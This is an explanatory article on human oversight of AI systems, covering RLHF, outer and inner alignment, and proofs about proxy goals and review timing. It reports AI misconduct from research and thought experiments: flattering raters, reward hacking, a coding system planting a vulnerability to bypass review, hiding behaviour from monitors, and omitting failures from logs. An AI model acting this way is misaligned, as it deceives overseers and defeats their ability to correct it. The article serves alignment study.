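# Human oversight as an outside check on an AI system's goals: what it can and cannot guarantee

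## How a human oversight loop works, and the difference between outer and inner alignment

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when its behaviour requires it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Researchers have studied how people supervise automatic systems for decades, in aviation and nuclear power among other fields. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

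A person can often check an output, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision, against the facts. A system's goal is harder to check because nobody writes it down. Engineers train a chatbot rather than program its behaviour rule by rule. They choose a measure for the system to score well on, called the training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the score is high. The goal that the finished system pursues is called its learned goal, and developers hope it matches the one they intended. Whether people outside the system can ensure that it does depends on what they can see and what their judgement can change.

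### One turn of the loop

In a human oversight loop, people outside a system repeatedly observe it, judge it and change something about it. For example, a shop might handle refund requests with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as email. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, sends the money and writes to the customer. An evaluator, the person whose judgement supplies the feedback, then sees some or all of this work, perhaps only the message to the customer or perhaps a log of every step, and decides whether the agent did well. That judgement can lead to changes in the agent's objective (the shop stops counting speed of reply), its training (the developer uses the verdict to adjust the agent) or its permissions (the agent may no longer send large sums on its own). The cycle repeats with the next complaint.

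The loop can break at any of these points. An evaluator who reads only the letter will not notice that the money went to the wrong account, and one who does notice may be unable to stop the payment. Gaube and colleagues say that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

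Human judgement has three uses in such a loop. It can serve as a training signal, which changes the system itself and so affects its behaviour even in cases that nobody reviewed. It can be required as approval before an action, which allows or blocks that one step without changing the system. It can also be used to audit actions afterwards, which is too late for the case at hand but can lead to retraining, tighter permissions or withdrawal. Gaube and colleagues classify oversight mainly by how widely it applies. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who watches performance drift over many patients and eventually retrains the system is doing systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues also include a compliance layer, where, for instance, a hospital officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

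The choice between approving an AI system's action in advance and reviewing it afterwards depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases as actions an agent cannot undo. Where irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the paper treats later review as insufficient and calls for confirmation prompts, undo functions where feasible, and limits that the deploying organisation can set. If each action awaiting approval blocks all the others, organisations have a reason to ask for fewer approvals, so the paper also recommends software that lets independent parts of a task continue while one step waits for a person.

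A monitor that flags an AI system's bad behaviour can become less useful as an audit if the developer also trains the system on its flags. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for more capable systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest keeping such a monitor out of training, since the system might learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The flags would then stop while the behaviour continued, so the developer could no longer rely on the monitor to detect it.

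### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most widely used way of turning human judgement into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it for tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily specify, such as scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score, so the method trains a second system, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' judgements and uses its predictions as the reward.

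Three processes run side by side:

- The system acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
- Software picks pairs of short clips of its behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, declares a tie or passes.
- A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far, and the new predictions go back into the first process.

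In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically answered a query in three to five seconds. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the system had only the reward model's estimate of what a person would have preferred. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

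Comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some tasks, and just as useful. To learn from them, one needs a rule that connects choices to values. In the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the probability that a person prefers a sequence of events s to a sequence s′ is

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))).

Here G(s) is the return of the sequence, the sum of the rewards along it (later rewards may count for less). The positive number β measures how reliably the person picks the better sequence. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

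Suppose a clip of a clean backflip is worth 3, a clip of a stumble is worth 1, and β is 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the rule predicts that the person will pick the backflip about 88% of the time. With β at 0.5, that drops to about 73%, and as β nears zero, it approaches 50%.

Training runs this calculation backwards, inferring the values from the person's choices, because the reward model starts without them. Suppose its first estimates are 1.5 for the backflip and 2.0 for the stumble, which give the backflip a σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, probability of being picked. The person picks the backflip. The penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.38, about 0.97, and the algorithm reduces it by raising the backflip's estimate and lowering the stumble's. At 1.9 and 1.6, the probability rises to 0.57 and the penalty falls to 0.55. After many comparisons, including the few in which the person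 picks the stumble, the backflip's estimate settles about 2 above the stumble's. The estimates may not be 3 and 1, because 103 and 101 would fit the choices equally well.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This assumption lowers the 88% in the example to about 84% and keeps any prediction from rising above 95%. Without it, one careless click on an obvious pair would count as a nearly impossible event and shift the estimates a lot.

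Even a reward model that fits well is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Training that pushes a proxy too far can produce results further from what people want, a problem known as over-optimisation. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons while the system was still learning kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This is one reason to use a loop rather than a single round of feedback at the start.

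### Outer and inner alignment

A reward model determines what training rewards, but even with a very good one, the system might still end up pursuing something else. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the two alignment problems their usual names. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective, which they call the "base objective", and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the system's learned goal, which they call the "mesa-objective", and the training objective.

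Flattery is an example of a failure of outer alignment. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe an AI assistant whose raters were more likely to approve of answers that matched their own views. The training objective then rewards agreement, so a system that learns it perfectly will tell people what they like to hear. In one experiment they cite, users said whether they liked an argument before a model commented on it, and the model's verdict agreed with the user's view 80% of the time.

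To illustrate inner alignment failure, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to navigate mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what the programmers want. But every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the system may go to a door or, just as competently, to a red object. An evaluator who watched all of the training and marked every run correctly could not have told which to expect. Researchers call competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of it in working systems.

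Hubinger and colleagues defined the inner alignment problem more narrowly than most people who now use the term. On their definition, it arises only if the trained system is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, so the optimiser in that case is the person who designed it. Whether a neural network is more like the designer or the cap depends on its internal workings and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues also allowed that developers might prevent such optimisers from forming, in which case the inner problem would not need solving. Later work uses the terms more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates outer failure with a badly specified goal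 and describes goal misgeneralisation only as "related to" inner misalignment.

### The dispute over the distinction

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that one cannot generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which part is inner. He sees the terms as belonging to one kind of strategy, which is to first develop an objective that captures what people want well enough and then build a system that has internalised it. Other strategies have different parts. Even within this two-step strategy, he did not expect the final techniques to divide neatly, and he treated outer alignment more as a warm-up problem that is useful to work on because it is easier.

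Attempts to classify actual failures support this. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) begins with a simple test for a trained system that behaves competently but badly in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would have given that behavior a high reward, and inner if it would have given a low one. The test works when the new environment resembles the training environment, as when a Go program trained against machines plays a human under the same rules. When the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and they can classify the same failure in opposite ways.

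Outer and inner alignment failures can be hard to tell apart, as a scenario from Shah, Irpan and colleagues shows. A developer rewards a coding system according to how many of its proposed changes human reviewers accept and deploy. The system learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code, and once it has wider permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy more changes without review. The failure is outer if the objective was "changes deployed", since that was the wrong objective, but it looks inner if the objective was "changes that a careful reviewer would want". Shah, Irpan and colleagues list both an incorrect training input and flawed reasoning inside the model as possible causes, and say that the two categories may not be clearly separable. *Outer Alignment*, an Alignment Forum wiki page by markovial, Pace and Dakara, goes further and says that even experienced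 researchers are often unable to tell the two apart.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay that the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in January 2023, Alex Turner argues that the two-step plan asks for things nobody needs. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Under the plan, they write a procedure that grades how many diamonds a proposal will produce, then build an AI that cares only about the grade, not about diamonds. That AI would have a strong incentive to look for proposals that the procedure overrates. The developers would therefore need a procedure that withstands their own AI's attempts to fool it, and Turner is 95% confident that any such grading procedure can be fooled.

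This rests on a different account of what training does. A loss function, the formula that scores a system's errors during training, produces a series of small adjustments to the system. Turner compares it to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat doesn't represent what the trainer wants, but it helps the dog learn to stand. Turner makes the same point about people, whose brains also have reward circuitry. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends is not maximising reward. On this view, human values are themselves inner alignment failures, and a programme to eliminate such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

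The argument from human values is an analogy, and Turner counts it as only about one bit of evidence, which changes the odds by a factor of two. Turner also concedes that in chess, where the program sees the whole board and the rules define a win exactly, developers can reward winning without worrying about what the reward chisels into the program. The essay also accepts that, other things being equal, developers should reward good acts and penalise bad ones. The chisel account does not yet establish which rewards produce which goals, a gap that Turner calls the central problem.

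Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied reward hacking, in which a system games its score instead of doing the task. They had a model solve coding problems under an instruction that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The model became more likely to hack. Every outcome it trained on was correct, but the written reasoning still showed the instruction's influence. In a later count, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. This result fits the chisel account, and it is also a fairly pure case of the worry behind the inner alignment problem, that a model can learn the wrong lesson from good feedback.

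That worry remains valid despite the criticism, and so does its outer counterpart. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Turner, still separate faulty training inputs from faulty reasoning inside the model. The two terms have not held up as categories that cover every failure, or as a recipe in which the system ends up caring about its own score. They are more useful as two questions about an oversight loop: did the feedback reward what people want in the cases they judged, and what did the system learn from it that will govern the cases they did not judge? *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a rough way to weigh the answers after a failure, by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, better evaluators could have prevented the failure. If hardly any change to them would have helped, the cause lies in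 how the system generalises, which better evaluators would not fix.

A gap between the learned goal and the training objective is not always bad. If raters reward flattery but the system somehow learns honesty, it is misaligned in the inner sense but better than if it had learned to flatter.

### What counts as a guarantee

From here on, a guarantee about a system's goals means a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions about the person, the system and what the person can see. Lang and colleagues restate one from earlier work on RLHF. If the person sees everything that happens in each sequence, the person's choices follow the rule σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), and there are enough comparisons to know the probability of each choice exactly, then the choices determine the return of every sequence, up to a constant added to all of them. This is because each probability corresponds to exactly one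 difference in return between two sequences. With β at 1, for example, an 88% preference corresponds to a difference of about 2. Together, these differences fix all the returns relative to one another, and adding the same constant to every return does not change which behaviour is best.

This is a strong result about outer alignment, but it does not cover inner alignment, because it concerns which behaviour is best in the person's judgement and not what a trained system will go on to pursue. Lang and colleagues state that real people do not follow the choice rule and that the rule is optimistic, so practice is likely to be at least as bad as the model. A proof that oversight fails under such favourable assumptions is therefore more worrying than it looks, and a proof that it succeeds is less reassuring.

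Even an accurate track record is weaker than a guarantee, because it describes average behaviour. On AXRP, Christiano gives the example of a system that behaves well except in one of every quadrillion decisions, when it starts killing people. If evaluators drew a billion of its decisions at random and judged every one correctly, they would have about a one in a million chance of seeing the exception. If the system then made a quadrillion decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

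Christiano prefers to divide the alignment problem by how much damage a single decision can do. If the reward function is good and no individual decision can do much damage, developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes as it acts. If one decision can be catastrophic, that correction comes too late. This division is appealing partly because the assumption that no single decision can do much damage is about the world in which the system operates, which people can examine without first understanding the system. Christiano distrusts assuming instead that the system will internalise whatever objective its developers train it on. He calls this a "magical ingredient" because researchers who assume it tend to end up with plans that depend mostly on it.

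## Proofs about a person who can revise the goal as results come in

If no single decision can do much damage, people can correct an AI system as it goes, but harm may still build up between corrections. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model for working out when this happens. In the model, a person gives a machine a goal, and the machine changes the world to score better on it. In one version, the person can replace the goal at regular intervals. The machine always pursues exactly the goal it last received, so the model assumes inner alignment and its results concern only outer alignment.

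### A goal that leaves something out

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes. Each measures something the person cares about, and the person's true utility U rises with every attribute. Attributes use up resources, so a state s is feasible only if a cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person cannot list everything that matters, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, leaving the rest "unmentioned". The machine then moves the state towards the highest feasible value of the proxy.

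Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Utility is highest, at 20, when every attribute is at 5. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing it puts both at about 7.07 and the other two at zero, which lowers utility to about 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, starting from a ranking with high diversity and well-being. True utility eventually fell below its starting level every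 time.

The missing utility is lost from the unmentioned attributes. By their Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If diversity were still above its floor, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering diversity a little and spending the freed resources on revenue, so the process would not have settled. The argument assumes only that the machine has a use for the resources that diversity takes up, not that it is hostile to diversity. The result may be harmless if the unmentioned attributes matter little or their floors are acceptable.

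Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops utility below the level. If the condition holds, then for every fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute and any level of utility, however low, pursuing the proxy eventually takes utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not have this effect. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to make the condition hold, because they make ever larger trades between attributes less and less worthwhile.

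Fixed goals also do badly in a model with no list of attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a goal must carry at least D/p bits of information about a person's wishes if a very capable machine is to pursue it safely. D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a machine that fully understands its surroundings, and p is the highest of those chances. When p is tiny, the goal has to rank a huge number of safe outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which of them will be achievable. For a coding agent, they suggest, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and there might be millions or billions of outcomes to describe. The main proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but a second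 version relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the goal while the system runs would reduce this burden, since the person could respond to outcomes as they arise. They do not establish when such updates would prevent a catastrophe. The model with attributes is simple enough that this question can be answered.

### Why the timing of a review matters

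*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Its main example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

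Suppose the world starts at x = 1 and y = 4.17, which uses the whole budget (2 + 18). The machine raises x by one unit a day and lowers y only as much as the budget requires.

| Day | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 3.17 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 3.25 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

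On the first day, the machine gives up 0.17 units of beauty to gain one unit of happiness, which is a good trade. By the end, it is giving up one unit of beauty to gain 0.08 units of happiness. The proxy rises the entire time, and its value doesn't show when true utility starts to fall.

The machine, the proxy and the starting point are fixed, so the outcome depends only on when the person reviews the results. Stopping the machine on day 2 leaves a gain of 1.41, stopping on day 3 leaves a gain of 0.83, and stopping on day 4 leaves a loss of 0.92. The decline is much faster than the rise. It takes 2.32 days to reach the peak, less than one more day to lose everything gained, and then about two hours to reach the lowest point. Someone who checks every two days would find a large improvement at the first review and the worst state on the whole path at the second.

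The loss stays small because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, x would end at 4.32 and utility at −5.68. In this example of Theorem 2, the machine would give up ten more units of beauty for an extra 0.07 of happiness.

In the model, every loss can be reversed. If the person made y the new proxy, the machine would give up happiness to regain beauty along the same curve. A recommender's designers may not be able to bring back a community that has left, and in such cases delaying a review does more harm than it does in the model.

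### What regular review guarantees

In the version with intervention, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fix an interval δ between reviews. At each review, the person sees the full history of the state, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off, which freezes the state. They assume that the person sees every attribute and that the machine accepts the correction. Both assumptions can fail, as later sections discuss.

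Even so, by Proposition 3, the best gain a person can guarantee is zero, which they get by switching the machine off immediately. The assumptions so far allow the machine to be wasteful. In the example, it could raise x from 1 to 1.001 while letting y drop from 4.17 to 0, which would improve the proxy but reduce true utility from 5.17 to about 1. Since the model puts no limit on how fast this can happen, no review interval is short enough to guarantee that the person catches it in time.

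Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient. It may move to a state only if no other state would do as well on the proxy while disturbing the attributes less. An efficient recommender can still sacrifice diversity to increase revenue, but it cannot reduce diversity without gaining revenue.

The person also needs a way to choose the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

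(∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s),

where s is the attribute's value. The top part is how much utility a small increase in the attribute adds, and the bottom part is how much of the budget it uses, so sensitivity is utility gained per unit of resources. In the two-attribute example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2^x ln 2), and that of y has the same form. At the start, this gives 0.72 for x and 0.08 for y, so a unit of resources does nine times as much good when spent on happiness. At the peak, both are 0.14. At (4.17, 1), beauty has the ninefold advantage.

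Suppose the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, weighed as the person would weigh them in the current state. By Theorem 3, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the current one. This is because the machine is moving resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The result is limited to nearby states because sensitivities change as the state changes. The proof also requires U and C to be smooth, with U concave (no increasing returns) and C convex (no falling costs).

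Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on timing. If the machine changes the world at a speed below ε and the person reviews the goal at intervals of δ, the state cannot move further than εδ between reviews. As long as every state within that distance is close enough in the sense of Theorem 3, each interval brings an improvement. The limit on distance depends only on the product of speed and review interval, so a machine that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often.

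The example shows how demanding this can be. Swapping the values of x and y leaves their sum unchanged, so when x is below y, the gain since the last review is gone once the machine has raised x to the old value of y. At one unit a day, the longest harmless wait is y − x days. This is more than three days at the start, but it falls to two days by the end of the first day and only 14 hours by the end of the second. A fixed schedule that works at the start can therefore fail later, when the best state is near. Suppose the person reviews daily and always picks the more sensitive attribute correctly. Utility still drops from 6.58 on day 2 to 6.00 on day 3. The person then switches the proxy to beauty, and utility returns to 6.58 on day 4. On day 5 the machine overshoots the other way, and utility drops to 6.00 again.

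The guarantee also stops holding when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied, which can happen before the system reaches the best state. In the recommender example with a two-attribute proxy, if revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.21, the total is 19.21. Moving some resources from well-being to the other three could raise it to 20. But the proxy can include only two of those three, and nothing stops the machine from taking resources from the third instead of from well-being.

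To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine regular review with a second remedy, which makes the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant. By itself, this remedy ensures that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. With both, the person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy at each review, and by Proposition 5 the process converges to the best feasible state. In the recommender's tie, this would force the machine to draw on well-being.

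Holding unmentioned attributes constant is not always a good idea. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee imagined a tree growing in the machine's surroundings. If the tree's height is an unmentioned attribute, the machine has to keep cutting the tree back. The referee also noted that the paper shows regular review to be sufficient under its assumptions, but not necessary. Another referee compared Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 to the familiar fact that someone climbing a slope ends up higher if each step goes uphill and is small enough.

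### When a fixed proxy ends up worse than doing nothing

How much a person needs reviews depends on how often a fixed proxy goes wrong, and Neth argues that compactness is a poor guide to that. One reason is that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm. The two-attribute example satisfies it, yet if the world starts at (2, 2), the proxy raises the person's utility from 4 to 4.25. Theorem 2 shows only that the proxy would do harm if the floors were low enough, and in this case the floor is too high.

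Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can still do harm if there is. For example, suppose utility is σ(x + y) instead of x + y, where σ is the function from the RLHF choice rule, with values between 0 and 1. The states rank in the same order, so the proxy fails in the same cases as before. But every state now has a utility above 0, however low its x or y, so the set of states with utility of at least 0 is unbounded and the compactness condition fails.

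Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, wherever true utility is at its highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Optimizing a fixed proxy drives all the unmentioned attributes to their floors, so it then misses the best state. It can still improve on the present state, as the start at (2, 2) shows. Actual Balance is stricter and requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimizing a fixed proxy to the end must then leave the person worse off than if the machine had done nothing.

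Actual Balance classifies the cases in the example correctly. The best feasible state without any beauty has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds for any starting state with a higher utility, including the one at 5.17, and fails for the one at 4. The condition depends only on how the person ranks states, so replacing x + y with σ(x + y) makes no difference.

Whether Actual Balance holds in practice depends on what the machine is replacing. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is often a reason for the way things are. That seems plausible for a research department that publishes papers of some significance and would suffer if it began to maximise only their number. It is less plausible if the present state is poor. In that case, a crude proxy may be an improvement even if nobody ever revises it. The condition also concerns only where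 the process ends, so a person cannot use it to decide when to hold the first review.

Neth also suggests measuring how much utility is lost by optimising a proxy. In the example, the proxy leads to a utility about 2.4 below the best feasible one. Finding out and maximising the true utility is worth doing if it would use up less utility than that. Optimising the proxy results in 0.92 less utility than leaving things alone.

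The proxies so far have all left something out, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every attribute and trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead to the state people like least among those where no attribute can be raised without lowering another. In their example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and is trained to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, that could mean as many meals as possible and no satisfaction at all.

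The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. In the two-attribute example, optimizing a proxy that weights happiness twice as heavily as beauty gives a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. Optimization sacrifices beauty entirely only when the proxy weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily. Getting the weights somewhat wrong can therefore reduce true utility far less than leaving an attribute out.

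Cross and colleagues also show how little a single check before deployment can rule out. Their smallest example is a railway junction with four possible switch settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent can agree with people about the value of the other three settings and still rate the crash highest. If it is powerful enough to bring about whatever it rates highest, its agreement on the other three does not prevent the crash. This too proves only that a bad case exists, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

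### What the person has to know

Regular review works in the model because the person knows a great deal. A NeurIPS referee objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing both the true utility function and the resource constraint, and that a person who knew the true utility function could give it to the machine. Neth makes a similar objection to Proposition 5. Different attributes belong in the proxy at different times, so the person must in principle be able to measure all of them and how much each one matters. But people adopt proxies because they cannot measure these things. Proposition 5 also requires the machine to keep attributes fixed that perhaps nobody can measure, which is harder still.

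The objection is somewhat too strong against Theorem 3. A person who can name only one attribute at a time does not need a formula for utility. They only need to know which attribute would benefit most from extra resources at the moment, and people often have a view on that. A head of department may be sure that the next hour is better spent checking results than writing another paper, without being able to put a number on either.

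Even this limited knowledge may not be enough to act on. From day 2.32 in the example, the right proxy is beauty. The person may realise this, but a machine cannot maximise something that nobody can measure, so the person can only stop.

Neth proposes a weaker remedy, called "chill optimization", that relies on stopping the machine. The person builds the best proxy available and lets the machine pursue it. If things start getting worse overall, the person stops the machine, looks for a better proxy and tries again. This does not guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the first moment. But it requires much less knowledge, because the person needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or which attribute is responsible.

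In the example, a person who noticed the change at once would stop at the peak utility of 6.64, without measuring beauty separately. Someone who compared each day with the day before would stop on day 3, at 6.00. Someone who reviewed the results every two days would first see a sign of trouble on day 4, when utility had already fallen to 4.25.

Neth points out that the effects of pursuing a proxy may also take time to appear, which can defeat the remedy even if the person watches constantly. Suppose changes in utility become visible one day late. Utility starts to fall on day 2.32, but the person doesn't see this until day 3.32, and the machine has eliminated all beauty by day 3.25. Reviewing more often would not help, because the evidence would still arrive a day late.

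The person must also know why things are getting worse. A natural disaster could lower utility while the machine is doing good, or other people could be working against it. It seems just as possible that other things going well could hide the harm a machine is doing. Finally, the machine has to let people switch it off. Neth thinks this is arguably easier to ensure than building the best proxy for every state.

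A person who cannot tell whether true utility is falling might still know roughly how far the proxy can be trusted. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use that knowledge to derive a rule for when to stop training. To test how common the problem is, they first trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, on proxies that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell as training optimized the proxy more strongly.

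Their rule treats an agent's behaviour as a point in space, with coordinates that record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how wrong the proxy is. Suppose the person knows this angle is at most θ. As long as training moves the agent nearly straight along the proxy's direction, the true reward must be rising too. When the agent reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and the proxy rises more slowly for the same distance travelled. The rule is to stop training when this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum, because beyond that point the true reward might be falling. For an angle of 30 degrees, that means stopping when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

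The same geometry applies to the two-attribute example. The angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees, and sin 45° is about 0.71. As the machine moves along the budget limit, the rate at which x rises drops to 0.71 of its maximum exactly at the peak, where x and y are both 3.32. A person who knew the angle could therefore stop the machine at the best moment by watching only the proxy.

In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time. But it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, which is often too early, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It also fails if the person trusts the proxy too much. With an assumed angle of 10 degrees in the two-attribute example, the machine would carry on to x = 4.09, where utility is down to 5.67. In the worst case, the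 result is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned and the amount of data behind it, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. They mostly leave to future work a method that would collect such judgements during training, at the points where the proxy is no longer a safe guide.

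## Proofs about a person who sees only part of the results or judges them wrongly

All these remedies need someone who can tell, at least roughly, whether things are getting better. An evaluator who reads only the end of a log or misses a flaw in the code may judge this wrongly, and training then builds the mistake into the system. Several papers since 2024 analyze the consequences mathematically. Like the model of an incomplete proxy, they mostly assume that the system ends up doing whatever scores best, so they are about outer alignment.

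### The favourable case

A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its value J is its average return. Under the guarantee for RLHF described earlier, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policy if the evaluator sees everything and follows the choice rule. Lang and colleagues note that the comparisons may not determine the reward for each step, but any rewards that produce the same returns make the same policy best.

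A system can sometimes learn to pick good answers from a limited number of human labels if the labels are correct. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that writes several answers to a prompt and has to pick a good one. People label the training answers good or bad without making mistakes, but the developers know only that people's standard belongs to some set of possible standards. The set's "alignment dimension" is the largest number of prompts, each with two answers, for which every way of calling one answer in each pair good and the other bad agrees with some standard in the set. Labels for some of these pairs reveal nothing about the rest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of labels is enough for any desired accuracy exactly when this dimension is finite. The system must also write good answers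 some of the time. If one in ten is good, it needs 44 tries for a 99% chance of at least one.

### When part of the work is hidden

Lang and colleagues then let the evaluator see only an observation, such as a log, while the agent still sees the full state of its surroundings. From an observation o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s that could have produced o. The evaluator chooses between observations by the same rule as before, but uses the return expected under this belief instead of the actual return.

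Ordinary RLHF takes no account of this. It treats the choices as judgements of what actually happened, so it credits each sequence with the return that the evaluator expected:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′).

Here O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the evaluator considers possible. J_obs is a policy's average G_obs. If the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest J_obs, the one that looks best to the evaluator.

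Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success is worth 5 and a failure −5. The evaluator correctly judges a visible failure at −5. When the log doesn't show the outcome, they think a success is 60% likely and judge the result at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = +1. An agent that has failed therefore gains 6 by leaving the failure out of the log.

The same incentive can lead to worse work. Suppose the agent can use a careful method that succeeds half the time and logs every outcome, or a sloppy method that succeeds 20% of the time and logs nothing. The careful method is worth 0 on average, and the evaluator rates it correctly. The sloppy method is worth −3 on average, but the evaluator rates it +1, so training selects it.

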